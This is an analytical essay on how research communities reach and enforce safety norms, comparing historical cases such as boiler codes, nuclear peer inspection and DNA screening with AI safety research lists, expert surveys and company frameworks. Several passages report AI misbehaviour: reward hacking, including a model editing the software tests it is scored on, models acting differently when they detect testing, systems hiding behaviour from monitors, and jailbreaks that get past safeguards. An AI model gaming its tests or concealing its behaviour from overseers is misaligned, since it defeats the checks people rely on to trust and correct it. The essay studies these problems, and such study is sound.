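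Oye asked senior managers why they followed voluntary screening rules. They said that screening was fairly cheap and lost them few customers, that they could blame delays on the government's guidelines, and that they feared lawsuits and regulation. One manager didn't want to have to argue, as gun makers do, that the user is to blame for deaths and not the product. Loke adds that four companies had 80% of the market, and that large drug companies pressed their suppliers to screen.

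Twenty years later, screening is still incomplete. ARI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) cites an expert estimate that 20% of orders go unscreened, and says nobody formally checks how well companies screen the rest. On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a policy that requires federally funded biologists to buy only from certified suppliers, which must use NIST-verified screening tools. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out that the policy takes full effect only in October 2027 and doesn't cover privately funded buyers. About a third of the world's suppliers are in China, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*.

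### What can 22 cases show?

The last column of the table gives the furthest stage of convergence that each case reached. Some of these entries are debatable.

| Case | Trigger | Enforcer | Measurable target | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions in cryptography | A solved example | Conferences | Yes | Enforced, with some evidence of less harm |
| Open cipher contests | Weakness of DES | NIST | Partly | Enforced |
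| Disclosure of software flaws | Slow vendors | Researchers who set deadlines | Yes | Followed by most |
| Orange Book | Break-ins by test teams | Government buyers, weakly | Yes | Agreed in words, with only the lower classes widely followed |
| Proof of ordinary programs | Unreliable large systems | None | Only with a written specification | Never agreed |
| Airliner software | Growing use of software | FAA | Yes | Enforced |
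| Byzantine generals | A solved example | None | Yes | Followed |
| Steamboat boilers | Explosions | Federal inspectors | Yes | Enforced, and probably reduced harm |
| American factory boilers | Brockton explosion | States | Yes | Enforced |
| Aviation incident reports | 1974 crash | None | No | Followed |
| Anesthesia monitoring | Malpractice payouts | Hospitals and courts | Yes | Enforced, with weak evidence of less harm |
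| Nuclear peer inspection | Three Mile Island | INPO, backed by the NRC | Partly | Enforced |
| Trial registration | Unpublished trials | Medical journals | Yes | Enforced by some journals |
| Fission secrecy, 1939 | Discovery of fission | None | No | Agreed in words by most |
| Fission secrecy, 1940 | War | Journals | No | Enforced |
| Recombinant DNA | New technique | NIH | No | Enforced |
| Bird flu | Two experiments | US government funders | No | Enforced without agreement |
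| Embryo editing | New technique | Some governments | No | Enforced in some countries |
| Mirror life | Technical report | US government funders | Yes | Followed so far |
| Nanotechnology | None | None | No | Agreed in words by a few |
| Synthetic biology code, 2006 | Fear of bioweapons | None | No | Not agreed |
| DNA synthesis screening | Newspaper story | Large customers | Partly | Followed for most orders |

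Eight conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 256 ways, so 22 cases can't show how much each contributes. (Loke had six cases for 32 combinations.) The cases also aren't independent, because six come from biology and some people at Berkeley in 2006 compared their own effort to Asilomar.

Anyone who already knows how a case ended can find conditions that seem to explain it. For example, if a newspaper story counts as a prominent risk, it is hard to imagine a success without one. The outcomes are also disputed. Maurer calls the physicists' secrecy a "spectacular success" that largely explains why Germany never built a working reactor, but Walker doubts that secrecy made so much difference. The sample favors well-known and sudden events, and Loke admits that it probably misses industries that gradually came to govern themselves.

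Such a sample is more useful for finding counterexamples. One clear success without a condition shows that the condition isn't necessary, and one clear failure with it shows that it isn't sufficient. Comparing pairs of cases that are alike in most other ways also helps.

### Testing the conditions

Research communities can agree without an accident, as cryptographers did on a definition of security and scientists did on mirror bacteria, which have hurt nobody. Accidents also often fail to produce agreement. Steamboat boilers killed people for decades before Congress passed an effective law. An accident seems to help most when a remedy already exists and someone can impose it, as Haas's account predicts.

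The threat of regulation mattered at Asilomar and in the DNA industry, but cryptographers and the physicists of 1940 reached agreement without it. Maurer notes that when physicists asked the War Department to censor their work, it refused and told them to do it themselves. The threat can also produce an agreement designed partly to keep the government away, such as Britain's private boiler inspections.

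In a small field, everyone is easier to reach, but each refusal does more damage. According to Maurer, only the laboratories at Columbia and in Paris were really competing over fission in early 1939, and Joliot's refusal was enough to end the agreement. Joliot had a Nobel Prize, as did Fermi, who disliked secrecy. Eminent scientists can therefore block a norm as well as promote one. Many eminent people attended the NATO software conferences, but they never agreed on a remedy.

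The evidence that gatekeepers matter is stronger because it comes from several of the paired comparisons. Physicists failed to keep fission secret in 1939 and succeeded in 1940, after Breit recruited the journals, though the war had also changed many minds. Medical journals that belonged to the editors' committee published far more registration numbers than those that only endorsed its rule. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes another pair in the history of the polygraph, or lie detector. Scientists repeatedly warned that it was unreliable. American courts mostly kept it out, but by 1983 employers were giving more than a million tests a year to screen workers. Congress banned most of this screening in 1988.

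Maurer thinks journal editors were good gatekeepers in 1940 partly because they were somewhat outside the community, so they could act more easily when some physicists objected. A large market can also serve as a gatekeeper across borders. Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign DNA suppliers may adopt screening to keep their access to American customers.

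Gatekeepers aren't always necessary. Engineers use solutions to the Byzantine generals problem because they want their own systems to work, and pilots report mistakes partly to avoid a suspension. A gatekeeper matters more when following a norm burdens one person and protects another. Having a gatekeeper isn't sufficient either. Government buyers could insist on high Orange Book ratings, but they often waived the requirement.

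A measurable target makes enforcement easier because it settles arguments about who has complied. But the Orange Book set detailed targets that few customers wanted, and the biologists at Asilomar agreed without a test for how dangerous an experiment was. Virologists also lacked such a test, and their dispute over bird flu research has lasted fifteen years.

Low cost helped DNA screening. Szilard evidently understood that cost mattered, since he proposed a fund to raise young physicists' salaries to make up for the papers they couldn't publish. But reporting nanomaterials was also cheap, and most companies didn't do it. Aircraft manufacturers follow much more expensive rules because they can't sell an airliner otherwise.

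Exposure to one another's failures gives members a reason to enforce a norm themselves. Maurer explains why this matters with a model by the economist Carl Shapiro, in which customers pay extra for high standards but a company can make a quick profit by secretly dropping them. Honesty pays if

p / r > c

where p is the extra profit the company earns each year from its reputation, r is the annual rate at which it discounts future money, and c is the one-time profit from cheating. With p at $100,000 and r at 10%, the reputation is worth $1 million, so a company that could make $2 million before anyone noticed would cheat. Its rivals may have no reason to look for cheating unless they would suffer too. Nuclear companies would, which is why they inspected one another so seriously. But the owner of Peach Bottom still ignored INPO until the government closed the plant.

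### Starting a norm and keeping it

Some conditions that help start a norm weaken once it exists. Memories of an accident fade, and self-governance can remove the threat of regulation. Oye thinks the DNA companies' voluntary rules took the urgency out of calls for a law.

The burden of screening can also grow over time. Delays hardly mattered when customers waited weeks for DNA anyway, but Oye expected more complaints as delivery became faster. Companies that screen now compete with companies that don't, and NTI reports that major American suppliers support a law covering the whole market. Screening can drive customers elsewhere, too. Oye noted in 2012 that the consortia often turned away buyers in Iran and Pakistan, and that both countries seemed to be building their own facilities.

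An agreement on encryption broke down in a similar way. The NSA worried that published research would help foreigners hide their messages. In 1979 it worked with the National Science Foundation and a universities' association to consult academics, who accepted that the agency had a legitimate need to review some research, within limits. Vermeer credits these talks with the early success of the controls. The government also restricted exports of strong encryption. Few businesses needed encryption at first, but banks and online shops later depended on it, and the restrictions cost American software companies sales abroad. By 1996 the consensus had largely gone, and most of the restrictions had gone within a few years. Vermeer blames a lack of continued consultation, though the growing economic cost might have ended the agreement anyway.

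The norms that lasted usually had someone with a continuing reason to check that people followed them, such as boiler insurers or INPO's members. The Asilomar rules instead had regular reviews, which let biologists drop restrictions they no longer needed.

### Agreement on the wrong problem

Agreeing on the wrong problem does less harm when people can easily revise the agreement. The 1997 definition of shared-key encryption left out tampering, but cryptographers could replace it by publishing a better one. The Orange Book's definition of a secure computer system was harder to replace because the government had built an evaluation program around it, and vendors spent years pursuing the program's ratings.

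Mistakes can also remain in standards after the rules that caused them have ended. To satisfy the export restrictions, engineers included deliberately weak encryption as an option in some standards. Vermeer reports that this practice was implicated in flaws that researchers found in 2023 in a radio standard used by public safety organizations, more than twenty years after most of the restrictions ended.

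DNA screening carries a similar risk. Companies have mostly looked for sequences from listed pathogens, so a dangerous sequence from an unlisted organism, or one designed from scratch, might get through. Experts raised this problem with Oye in 2012. A supplier could follow the agreed procedure and still ship something dangerous, and its certificate might make everyone less watchful. To address this, the new American policy has NIST maintain the list and test suppliers with simulated attacks, but it requires a policy review only every four years.

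A rule can be strictly enforced without becoming hard to correct. American states enforce ASME's boiler code by law, but engineers write it and now publish a new edition every two years.

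## What has AI safety research agreed on so far?

AI safety researchers have been listing their main problems for at least ten years, and the lists overlap a good deal. But for most of what worries them, they have no test comparable to ASME's formula, which a boiler inspector can use to calculate how much pressure a boiler can safely hold.

### Ten years of lists

Much of the early public discussion of AI accidents was about superintelligent machines, which some critics found too speculative. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, instead chose five problems that researchers could already study by experiment. They illustrated these with an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

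- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- Reward hacking: the robot earns a reward when it sees no mess, so it switches off its camera.
- Scalable oversight: nobody has time to check everything the robot throws away, so it must learn from a few answers to treat a lost phone differently from a candy wrapper.
- Safe exploration: while trying out ways to mop, the robot puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
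- Distributional shift: the robot takes habits it learned in an office to a factory floor, where they are dangerous.

"Side effect" is very hard to define. Amodei and colleagues considered penalizing a robot for any difference between the room now and the room at the start, but the robot would then also try to stop people from moving things. Comparing the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing works better, but doing nothing can be unsafe if the robot is carrying a heavy box. They also considered penalizing the robot for having influence, measured by how precisely it can control what happens. By this measure, a button that cuts off power to a million homes gives the robot little influence, because the robot can only press it or not press it. To reduce the penalty, the robot might also smash a vase so that it no longer has the option of breaking it later.

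*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned several of these problems into small computer games with exact rules. In one, the shortest route to the goal pushes a box into a corner, where it gets stuck for good. Two standard learning algorithms earned plenty of the reward they were given but, as expected, failed the games in which that reward left out part of what the designer wanted, because they had no way to detect the omission. The games let researchers score algorithms on these problems, but a program could learn to keep boxes out of corners without solving the general problem of side effects.

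Five years later, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) revised the list for machine learning (ML), which means building systems that learn from examples. It named four areas. Robustness means withstanding attacks and rare events, and monitoring means detecting misuse and unexpected abilities. Alignment means giving systems goals that match human values. Systemic safety covers the surroundings in which people use AI, such as insecure computer networks. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that the 2021 list defines safety more broadly than the 2016 one. Two of the 2021 paper's four authors, Jacob Steinhardt and John Schulman, had also worked on the 2016 list, so the overlap between the lists is weaker evidence of agreement across the field than it looks.

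Later lists involved far more people. In April 2025, more than 100 participants from 11 countries, including staff of leading American AI companies and Chinese research institutes, met in Singapore. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) combined earlier lists, including some from AI companies, into *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which they revised after the participants commented. A second meeting in May 2026 led to an update, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026).

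| Problem | 2016 | 2021 | Singapore, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Yes | Yes, as "proxy gaming" | Yes |
| Unfamiliar conditions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Oversight with limited human time | Yes | Partly | Yes, including AI that oversees other AI |
| Side effects | Yes | Yes, within alignment | Only as part of specifying goals |
| Safe exploration | Yes | No separate heading | No separate heading |
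| Deliberate attacks and misuse | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI that behaves differently when tested | No | As a future possibility | Yes |
| Society's ability to cope with failures | No | Partly | Yes, as one of four main areas |

Safe exploration probably became less prominent because the language models that now dominate the field learn mainly from text, and much less by trying things out in the physical world. Reward hacking, by contrast, was largely a thought experiment about a robot's camera in 2016, but by 2026 it was a leading concern for people who design AI tests, because models exploit loopholes in the tests.

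Hendrycks and colleagues had also warned that systems might learn to hide their behavior from monitors. They cited simulated organisms that evolved to "play dead" whenever a researcher's program was monitoring them. In 2026 the testing organization Apollo Research found that the outputs of one of Anthropic's Claude models mentioned being tested so often that the results weren't reliable evidence about its alignment. The later lists therefore reflect what researchers have observed as well as what is fashionable.

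The other main consensus document, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), is meant for governments. It summarizes the evidence on AI risks and was written with help from more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organizations. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. The 2026 edition left these out to focus on risks from the most capable systems, partly because a United Nations panel was covering the broader concerns. Neither edition recommends policies, which presumably makes it easier for so many governments to take part.

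### Could anyone tell if a problem were solved?

Most items on these lists describe a concern without specifying what would count as resolving it. Alignment is the clearest example. Song and colleagues note that researchers define it in several ways, not all of them compatible, and offer a glossary without claiming that its definitions are better than others. In practice, much research takes alignment to mean that an AI behaves as intended, but this doesn't specify what was intended or how to check the AI's behavior in situations nobody has tried. People also disagree about how AI should behave, and the Singapore documents call this disagreement "fundamentally unsolvable", though voting and similar procedures can help manage it.

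Participants in the Singapore process didn't need to agree on how large the dangers are either. Song and colleagues report that some experts find it implausible that humans might lose control of AI within several years, while others think it likely. The participants still agreed on topics for research, much as the biologists at Asilomar in 1975 agreed on precautions while disagreeing about the danger.

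At least one item, calibration, is much more precise. Hendrycks and colleagues want models to be calibrated, so that when a model gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains 70% of the time. Anyone with enough forecasts and a record of the weather can check this. But a calibrated forecast can still be useless. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated by announcing a 30% chance every morning, which doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Models are also harder to keep calibrated on data unlike their training data, where people most need to know whether to trust the model.

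Researchers can make some of the vaguer problems testable by creating examples with known answers. Hendrycks and colleagues suggested planting hidden flaws in models to see whether detection methods find them. This test can rule out methods that miss the planted flaws, but a method that passes might still miss flaws that arise during training, because nobody knows whether the two kinds look alike.

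In the 2026 Singapore document, Bengio and colleagues would like numerical limits on the chance of dangerous behavior, as engineers have for jet engines and nuclear reactors. They acknowledge that current methods can't provide strong assurances of this kind for the most advanced AI systems.

### The definition that caught on

Machine-learning researchers did agree on a precise definition of one safety problem. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small for people to notice could make a program mislabel a picture. Researchers came to call a classifier robust on an image x if

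f(x + δ) = f(x) for every change δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

Here f(x) is the label the program gives the image, ε is the largest change allowed, and p determines how to measure the change. In the most common version (p = ∞), no number in the image may change by more than ε.

The images in a popular test set are 32 by 32 pixels. Each pixel has three color values from 0 to 255, which makes 3,072 numbers, and an attacker is usually allowed to change each number by at most 8. A color value of 100 could become anything from 92 to 108, which is hard to see, but small changes can add up. A crude classifier might add half of the numbers, subtract the other half, and choose a label from the total. An attacker who raises each number in the first half by 8 and lowers each one in the second half by 8 shifts the total by 3,072 × 8, or 24,576. Replacing a single number could shift it by at most 255.

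The definition spread because it was easy to use. Researchers needed only a standard set of images and a computer, and a single successful attack could show that a program wasn't robust on a given image. In 2017 Aleksander Madry and colleagues provided a method worth copying, which was to train the program on the most damaging changes an attack could find. Others could then compete to raise the percentage of images that a program still labeled correctly under attack. By 2024 the best programs had reached about 74% on the small test images, while ordinary programs labeled more than 99% of the unaltered images correctly.

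A clear definition also helped researchers expose bad work. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defenses that a leading conference had just accepted. Seven of them mostly made weaknesses harder for the usual attacks to find. The researchers broke six of these completely and the seventh partly. Without an agreed limit on the attacker, the defenses' designers could have called the attacks unfair.

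Real attackers have no reason to respect the limit. That same year, Justin Gilmer and colleagues complained that papers on small changes rarely described a realistic attacker who would be restricted to them. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues pointed out that malicious software only has to get past the detector and needn't resemble any harmless program, and that someone can get a picture past a copyright filter by rotating it. Like Bell and LaPadula's rules for secure computers, the definition left out routes that an attacker could easily take.

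Language models made the mismatch worse. An attacker can type anything, and someone has to judge whether the answer is harmful to know if the attack succeeded. In one competition, people found more than 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 AI systems already in use, according to the 2026 Singapore document.

In 2025, Javier Rando and colleagues argued in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that a decade of work had made slow progress even on small changes to images, and that the newer problems were less clearly defined and harder to measure. They feared that another decade might achieve just as little. Leo Schwinn and colleagues drew a different lesson the same year. They thought research on language models was repeating old mistakes and needed simpler, more measurable goals. Simpler goals are reasonable if researchers remember that they are stand-ins for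 the real problem. The small-change definition was at least easier to abandon than the Orange Book's, because no government had built a certification program on it.

### How far do the experts agree?

Lists and signatures hide disagreement, so it helps to ask people separately. For *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical research, and 53 did so. Respondents scored each area from 1 to 5 on whether solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm (more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage), and on whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant progress. The product of the two averages determined each area's rank. Forecasting which new abilities will emerge as models grow ranked first, with 21.25 out of 25 (5.00 × 4.25).

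That perfect 5.00 came from three people. Respondents rated only subjects they knew, so most areas had few ratings. Twenty-nine areas had too few ratings to analyze, including every area on fairness, privacy, ethics and accountability. O'Brien and colleagues also found many respondents by looking up who had written the main papers in each area. People who have spent years on a subject are likely to think it important, so the survey may overstate how much the wider field would agree.

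The pattern of disagreement is more informative than the ranking. The experts agreed most about detecting and measuring dangers, and disagreed most about how to build safer systems. Sixteen people rated research on finding a model's hidden or unmeasured abilities, and their scores typically fell within about half a point of the average. Twelve people rated research on building AI that is robust and verifiable by design, and their scores typically differed from the average by about 1.7 points, a very wide spread on a five-point scale. Robustness to small changes, the subject with the field's clearest definition, came 65th of the 76 areas that had enough ratings, though only four people rated it.

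*TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026), looked at more specific judgments. Using 92 pairs of safety research proposals that experts had compared, it estimated that a human would match the experts' choice 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A 77% match rate is what we would see if everyone agreed on 54% of the pairs and guessed on the other 46%, matching on half of those by luck.

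This level of agreement isn't unusually low. In 2014 the organizers of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, had two committees judge the same 166 papers, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them. The comparison is rough, because the committees rejected most papers and would have agreed on many of them by chance. But it suggests that safety researchers may be no more divided about which work is good than machine-learning researchers in general. AI models have so far been little help in judging work. The best model in *TASTE* matched the experts 60% of the time. In a November rerun by Sarah Wang, two of three newer models scored near chance and the third scored below chance.

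### From principles to company rules

AI researchers have also tried to agree on conduct. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, brought researchers and others to Asilomar, where biologists had met in 1975. The meeting produced 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of the participants. About 2,000 AI researchers had signed them by 2021, when Hendrycks and colleagues cited them.

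Under one principle, teams that develop AI should cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety. Few people would object to that, which helps explain how it passed such a high threshold, but it includes no way to tell whether a company has cut a corner. Jack Stilgoe and Andrew Maynard, who study how societies govern new technologies, objected in the *Guardian* that the future of AI needed messier and more democratic discussion than a meeting of insiders could offer. The principles reached agreement in words, the first stage of convergence, but it is hard to show that they got further. The same paper that cited them in 2021 warned that competition might push companies to take shortcuts on safety.

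The safety frameworks that AI companies began publishing in 2023 are more specific. In a typical framework, the company commits to adding certain protections before releasing a model if tests show that it has a certain dangerous ability. In the international report, Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. Several companies added safeguards to new models that year after tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Some companies have therefore reached the second stage, following the norm in practice.

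Enforcement is much weaker. Most of these measures are voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to write some into law. The 2026 Singapore document notes that some companies revised their frameworks when a model crossed a threshold they had set. Revising a badly chosen threshold may be sensible, but a medical researcher can't revise a journal's registration rule after breaking it.

There is also little evidence for the fourth stage, reduced harm. AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* reports that the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled in 2025, but that the frameworks' effectiveness was uncertain. Testing has also become less reliable, and a promise to act on test results is worth little if the model can detect that it is being tested. According to the 2026 Singapore document, developers could have prevented many recent incidents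 with methods they already had. Better research wouldn't have helped in those cases unless companies also had a stronger reason to use it.

### An accord with deadlines

The White House has tried to supply such a reason. On September 29, 2026, AI companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI.) On December 3, the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

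This agreement is still only in words, but outsiders will soon be able to see whether the companies follow it, since it is far easier to check whether a company has hired an auditor than whether it has cut corners. It is less clear what the auditors will check, because the minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until January 31, 2027, a month after the auditors are due.

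Anthropic went further on its own. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next large model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days before using each new top model in research on making AI more capable.

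A delay costs money, so it is better evidence of commitment than a signature. The direct effect of Anthropic's delay may be tiny, because smaller-scale research continues and so do Anthropic's competitors. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous abilities by a median of two or three days. The delay isn't yet a norm, because Anthropic has changed only its own schedule, whereas the biologists of 1974 asked everyone in their field to stop certain experiments. It would become a norm if other companies came to expect such delays of one another.

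### A limit without a measure

On the day of Amodei's announcement, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that all AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested basing the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

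To calculate it, a tester shows the model a passage piece by piece and records the probability that the model gave to each piece that actually came next. For N pieces,

perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N))^(1/N)

Suppose a model gives the next three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of 64 is 4, so the model's perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity.

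Perplexity has some of the qualities that made bounded robustness popular. It is a single number that companies can calculate with little compute, and it has improved fairly steadily as models have grown. But it is an odd way to compare AI with people. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that even fairly small language models predicted text better than humans did, although those models were far less capable than people at most kinds of work. A limit on perplexity would therefore have to be set well beyond the human score, and somebody would have to decide how far.

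Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. The international report supports the first objection. Bengio and colleagues found that improvements increasingly come from what developers do after a model's initial training on text, and from letting models use more computing power while answering. Two models with the same perplexity could therefore differ greatly in what they can do.

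Neither company is neutral, since a limit could hurt whichever was closer to it. They seem to agree that some limit would be useful, but companies can't follow or enforce one until they agree on what to measure. Kaplan also warned that a limit on perplexity would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and earns rewards for success. Reward hacking arises in this kind of training.

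## Do the precedents carry over to AI?

If a model rewarded for passing software tests learns to edit the tests, it has found a weakness that its designers overlooked, much as an attacker would, even though no attacker is involved. Researchers disagree about whether this similarity makes computer security a good precedent for AI safety, and they have similar disagreements about cryptography, safety engineering and nuclear inspection.

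### Is training like an attack?

In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest researchers to warn about advanced AI, made the case for computer security as a precedent in the dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*. Suppose a program accepts one kilobyte of input, which allows about 10²⁴⁰⁰ different inputs, and 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave. A machine trying a billion random inputs a second wouldn't hit a bad one before the end of the universe, but someone who understands the program might find one quickly.

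Yudkowsky thinks an attacker's search for failures matters more than the attacker's malice. Any process that selects strongly for certain outcomes can find failures that would almost never happen by chance. Training is one such process because it keeps adjusting a model toward whatever scores well.

If so, patching known failures won't be enough. Yudkowsky compares two ways of protecting passwords. A programmer could encrypt the password file and hide the key somewhere else, then encrypt that key too, and so on up to seven keys, but an attacker who can read the first two hidden files can probably read the rest. A better design stores only a hash of each password, which lets the computer check a password without keeping a copy. Similarly, if a company leaves an AI to improve itself overnight, it could have the AI stop after a set amount of improvement and wait for approval, so that nobody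 has to guess how fast it might improve.

Alignment researcher Quintin Pope replied in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023) that training usually has no adversary. If a security product blocks 99% of new attacks, attackers switch to the other 1% and the product soon blocks almost nothing, but the training algorithm won't adapt to defeat a method that gives models good values 99% of the time. Pope accepts that users attack models after release and that a badly misaligned AI would itself be an adversary, but thinks researchers should aim to avoid creating one.

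Pope also points out that security researchers can usually tell when they have broken something, while alignment researchers usually can't. This makes cryptography's norm of public attack harder to copy.

*Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* argues that a system smarter than its designers could discover which of their safety assumptions are false. The designers would want the system to behave as if those assumptions were true, but training would push it to act on the facts. They would then have reason to wish the system were less capable, as people do with an opponent.

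Reward hacking supports Yudkowsky here, because training can turn a rare loophole into a model's usual behavior. But Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, point out that OpenAI's models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them and fixed the problems it observed. (The three founded Mechanize, which works on automating jobs with AI, so they have a stake in the argument.) Their example is good evidence that patching works on failures people notice, but much weaker evidence about failures that appear only when nobody is testing.

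### Can a game define AI security?

Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, tried to define security formally for AI, as Goldwasser and Micali had for ciphers. (Tadayoshi Kohno is the professor whose students reviewed the security of everyday things.) Their definition uses a test, φ, which takes a prompt, any background material and the system's answer. The answer passes if it is correct, useful and harmless.

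With no attacker present, the answer must pass with probability at least p. In the security game, an attacker gets certain powers, such as seeing the model's internals or slipping text into the documents it reads. The attacker wins if the answer fails the test, and has an advantage of

Adv = Pr[attacker wins] − (1 − p)

Suppose an assistant gives bad answers 5% of the time without an attack, so p is 0.95. If an attacker can make it fail 60% of the time, the attacker's advantage is 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55. The system is secure if no attacker with limited computing power can get more than some small advantage.

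This makes proofs possible. Villa and colleagues consider one system that proposes answers and another that vets them. They prove that if each meets the definition for its own part of the test, the two combined meet it for the whole test. They also show that a common definition of private training data is too strict, because a classifier that met it couldn't tell cats from dogs.

Nobody can write φ as a program, as Villa and colleagues acknowledge. An assistant asked "What is my next meeting?" might reply "The one after your current meeting," which is correct but useless. The test also depends on what the developer wants. If the developer wants an AI to teach that elephants can fly, the AI passes by saying so. Goldwasser and Micali avoided this difficulty by counting an attacker as successful if it learned anything at all about a message, so nobody had to judge what the sender intended.

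Narrower goals are easier to define. The FIDES system labels an AI agent's data and tools by secrecy and trustworthiness, then enforces fixed rules about where information may go, much as Bell and LaPadula's rules did. Such a rule could stop an assistant from emailing a confidential file to a stranger, whatever instructions it had read. But people have to assign the policies by hand, and Villa and colleagues say it is unclear how often the rules halt the agent.

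The cryptographers' method therefore seems likely to carry over to particular rules about information, but much less likely to carry over to alignment as a whole. Even a precise definition doesn't guarantee progress. Nicholas Carlini, who helped break the image classifiers' defenses in 2018, presented his field as a warning to alignment researchers in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*.

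### Fixing parts and neglecting organizations

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI safety researchers keep improving components such as models, filters and benchmarks but neglect the organizations that use them. (AUC is a common score for a model's accuracy.) One of its examples is a program that selected patients for extra medical care, using the cost of each patient's care as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. American hospitals and doctors spend less on Black patients than on others with the same conditions, so the program underestimated Black patients' needs. The developers had worried about bias but hadn't seen it in their choice of measure. A model that predicted costs more accurately would have made the same mistake.

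Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, adds that a reliable component can be dangerous and an unreliable one can be safe. A government can use very accurate facial recognition to persecute a minority. Airlines can use imperfect weather forecasts because pilots know how to respond when a forecast is wrong.

Kroll and colleagues recommend remedies such as senior safety staff, rewards for habitual critics and honest reviews after near misses. Airlines and nuclear companies took similar steps, and nothing about language models prevents AI companies from doing the same. This advice also fits the Singapore document's finding that many recent incidents were preventable.

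Standard hazard analysis is harder to copy because it relies on engineers knowing what each part does and how it can fail, and nobody can describe a large AI model that way. Dobbe agrees that these models are inscrutable and concludes that many safety-critical settings should use simpler systems. That may be right for a hospital, but it doesn't help people assess the general-purpose models that companies already sell.

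*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) identifies a related problem with numerical targets. Aircraft engineers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. AI researchers have no comparable accident record or agreed list of failures, and AI systems keep changing.

Kroll and colleagues reject the view that AI is so new that safety science must start again, and they have plenty of evidence from past disasters. They also reject discussion of risk "from AI" itself, but this doesn't follow from the first point. Better management makes people more likely to act on a warning, but it can't show how a model will behave in an untested situation.

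### A nuclear-style inspectorate

In September 2026 David Victor, a professor of public policy at the University of California, San Diego, proposed in the Los Angeles Times that AI companies create their own version of INPO. Victor, who sits on INPO's advisory board, thinks it succeeded partly because it helps companies find dangers but leaves penalties to the government, and because the industry supplied the best experts. He warns that review by people who don't know what to look for can be worse than no review.

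Others in AI have made similar suggestions. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for evaluators inside companies, but Victor thinks they would lack independence. In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind outlined a scheme based on self-regulation in finance.

Rivalry is an obstacle. In 1979 most American electric utilities had regional monopolies, so a visiting engineer had little reason to steal anything. AI companies compete for the same customers, and a visitor might learn very valuable secrets. Victor accepts that few companies will lend their key staff or risk their secrets, and suggests that the inspectorate recruit its own engineers from the many who worry about alignment. This seems workable if the inspectorate pays well.

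Nuclear companies policed one another because an accident at one could hurt them all. Rivalry also weakens this incentive among AI companies. A serious AI accident might turn the public against the whole industry, but it might also send the careless company's customers to its competitors.

AI's lack of a credible regulator is a bigger problem, since even INPO needed the NRC's backing at Peach Bottom. Victor thinks AI's biggest problem may be that the government seems to have lost the ability to intervene credibly, whoever is president. Without the threat of government intervention, a company that disliked its inspection could leave the group that inspected it.

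### Rules for alignment research

Navaie proposed eight rules of conduct for alignment researchers in July 2026. Researchers would publish their plans before an experiment, report failures as well as successes, and keep a running list of what they don't know. For a major safety claim, they would have at least one outside team try to break the result. The requirements grow with the stakes, so someone with an early idea would only have to do a few things, such as label it as conjecture, while a company using research to justify releasing a model would normally follow all eight rules. Researchers could withhold dangerous details but would have to record publicly that they had done so.

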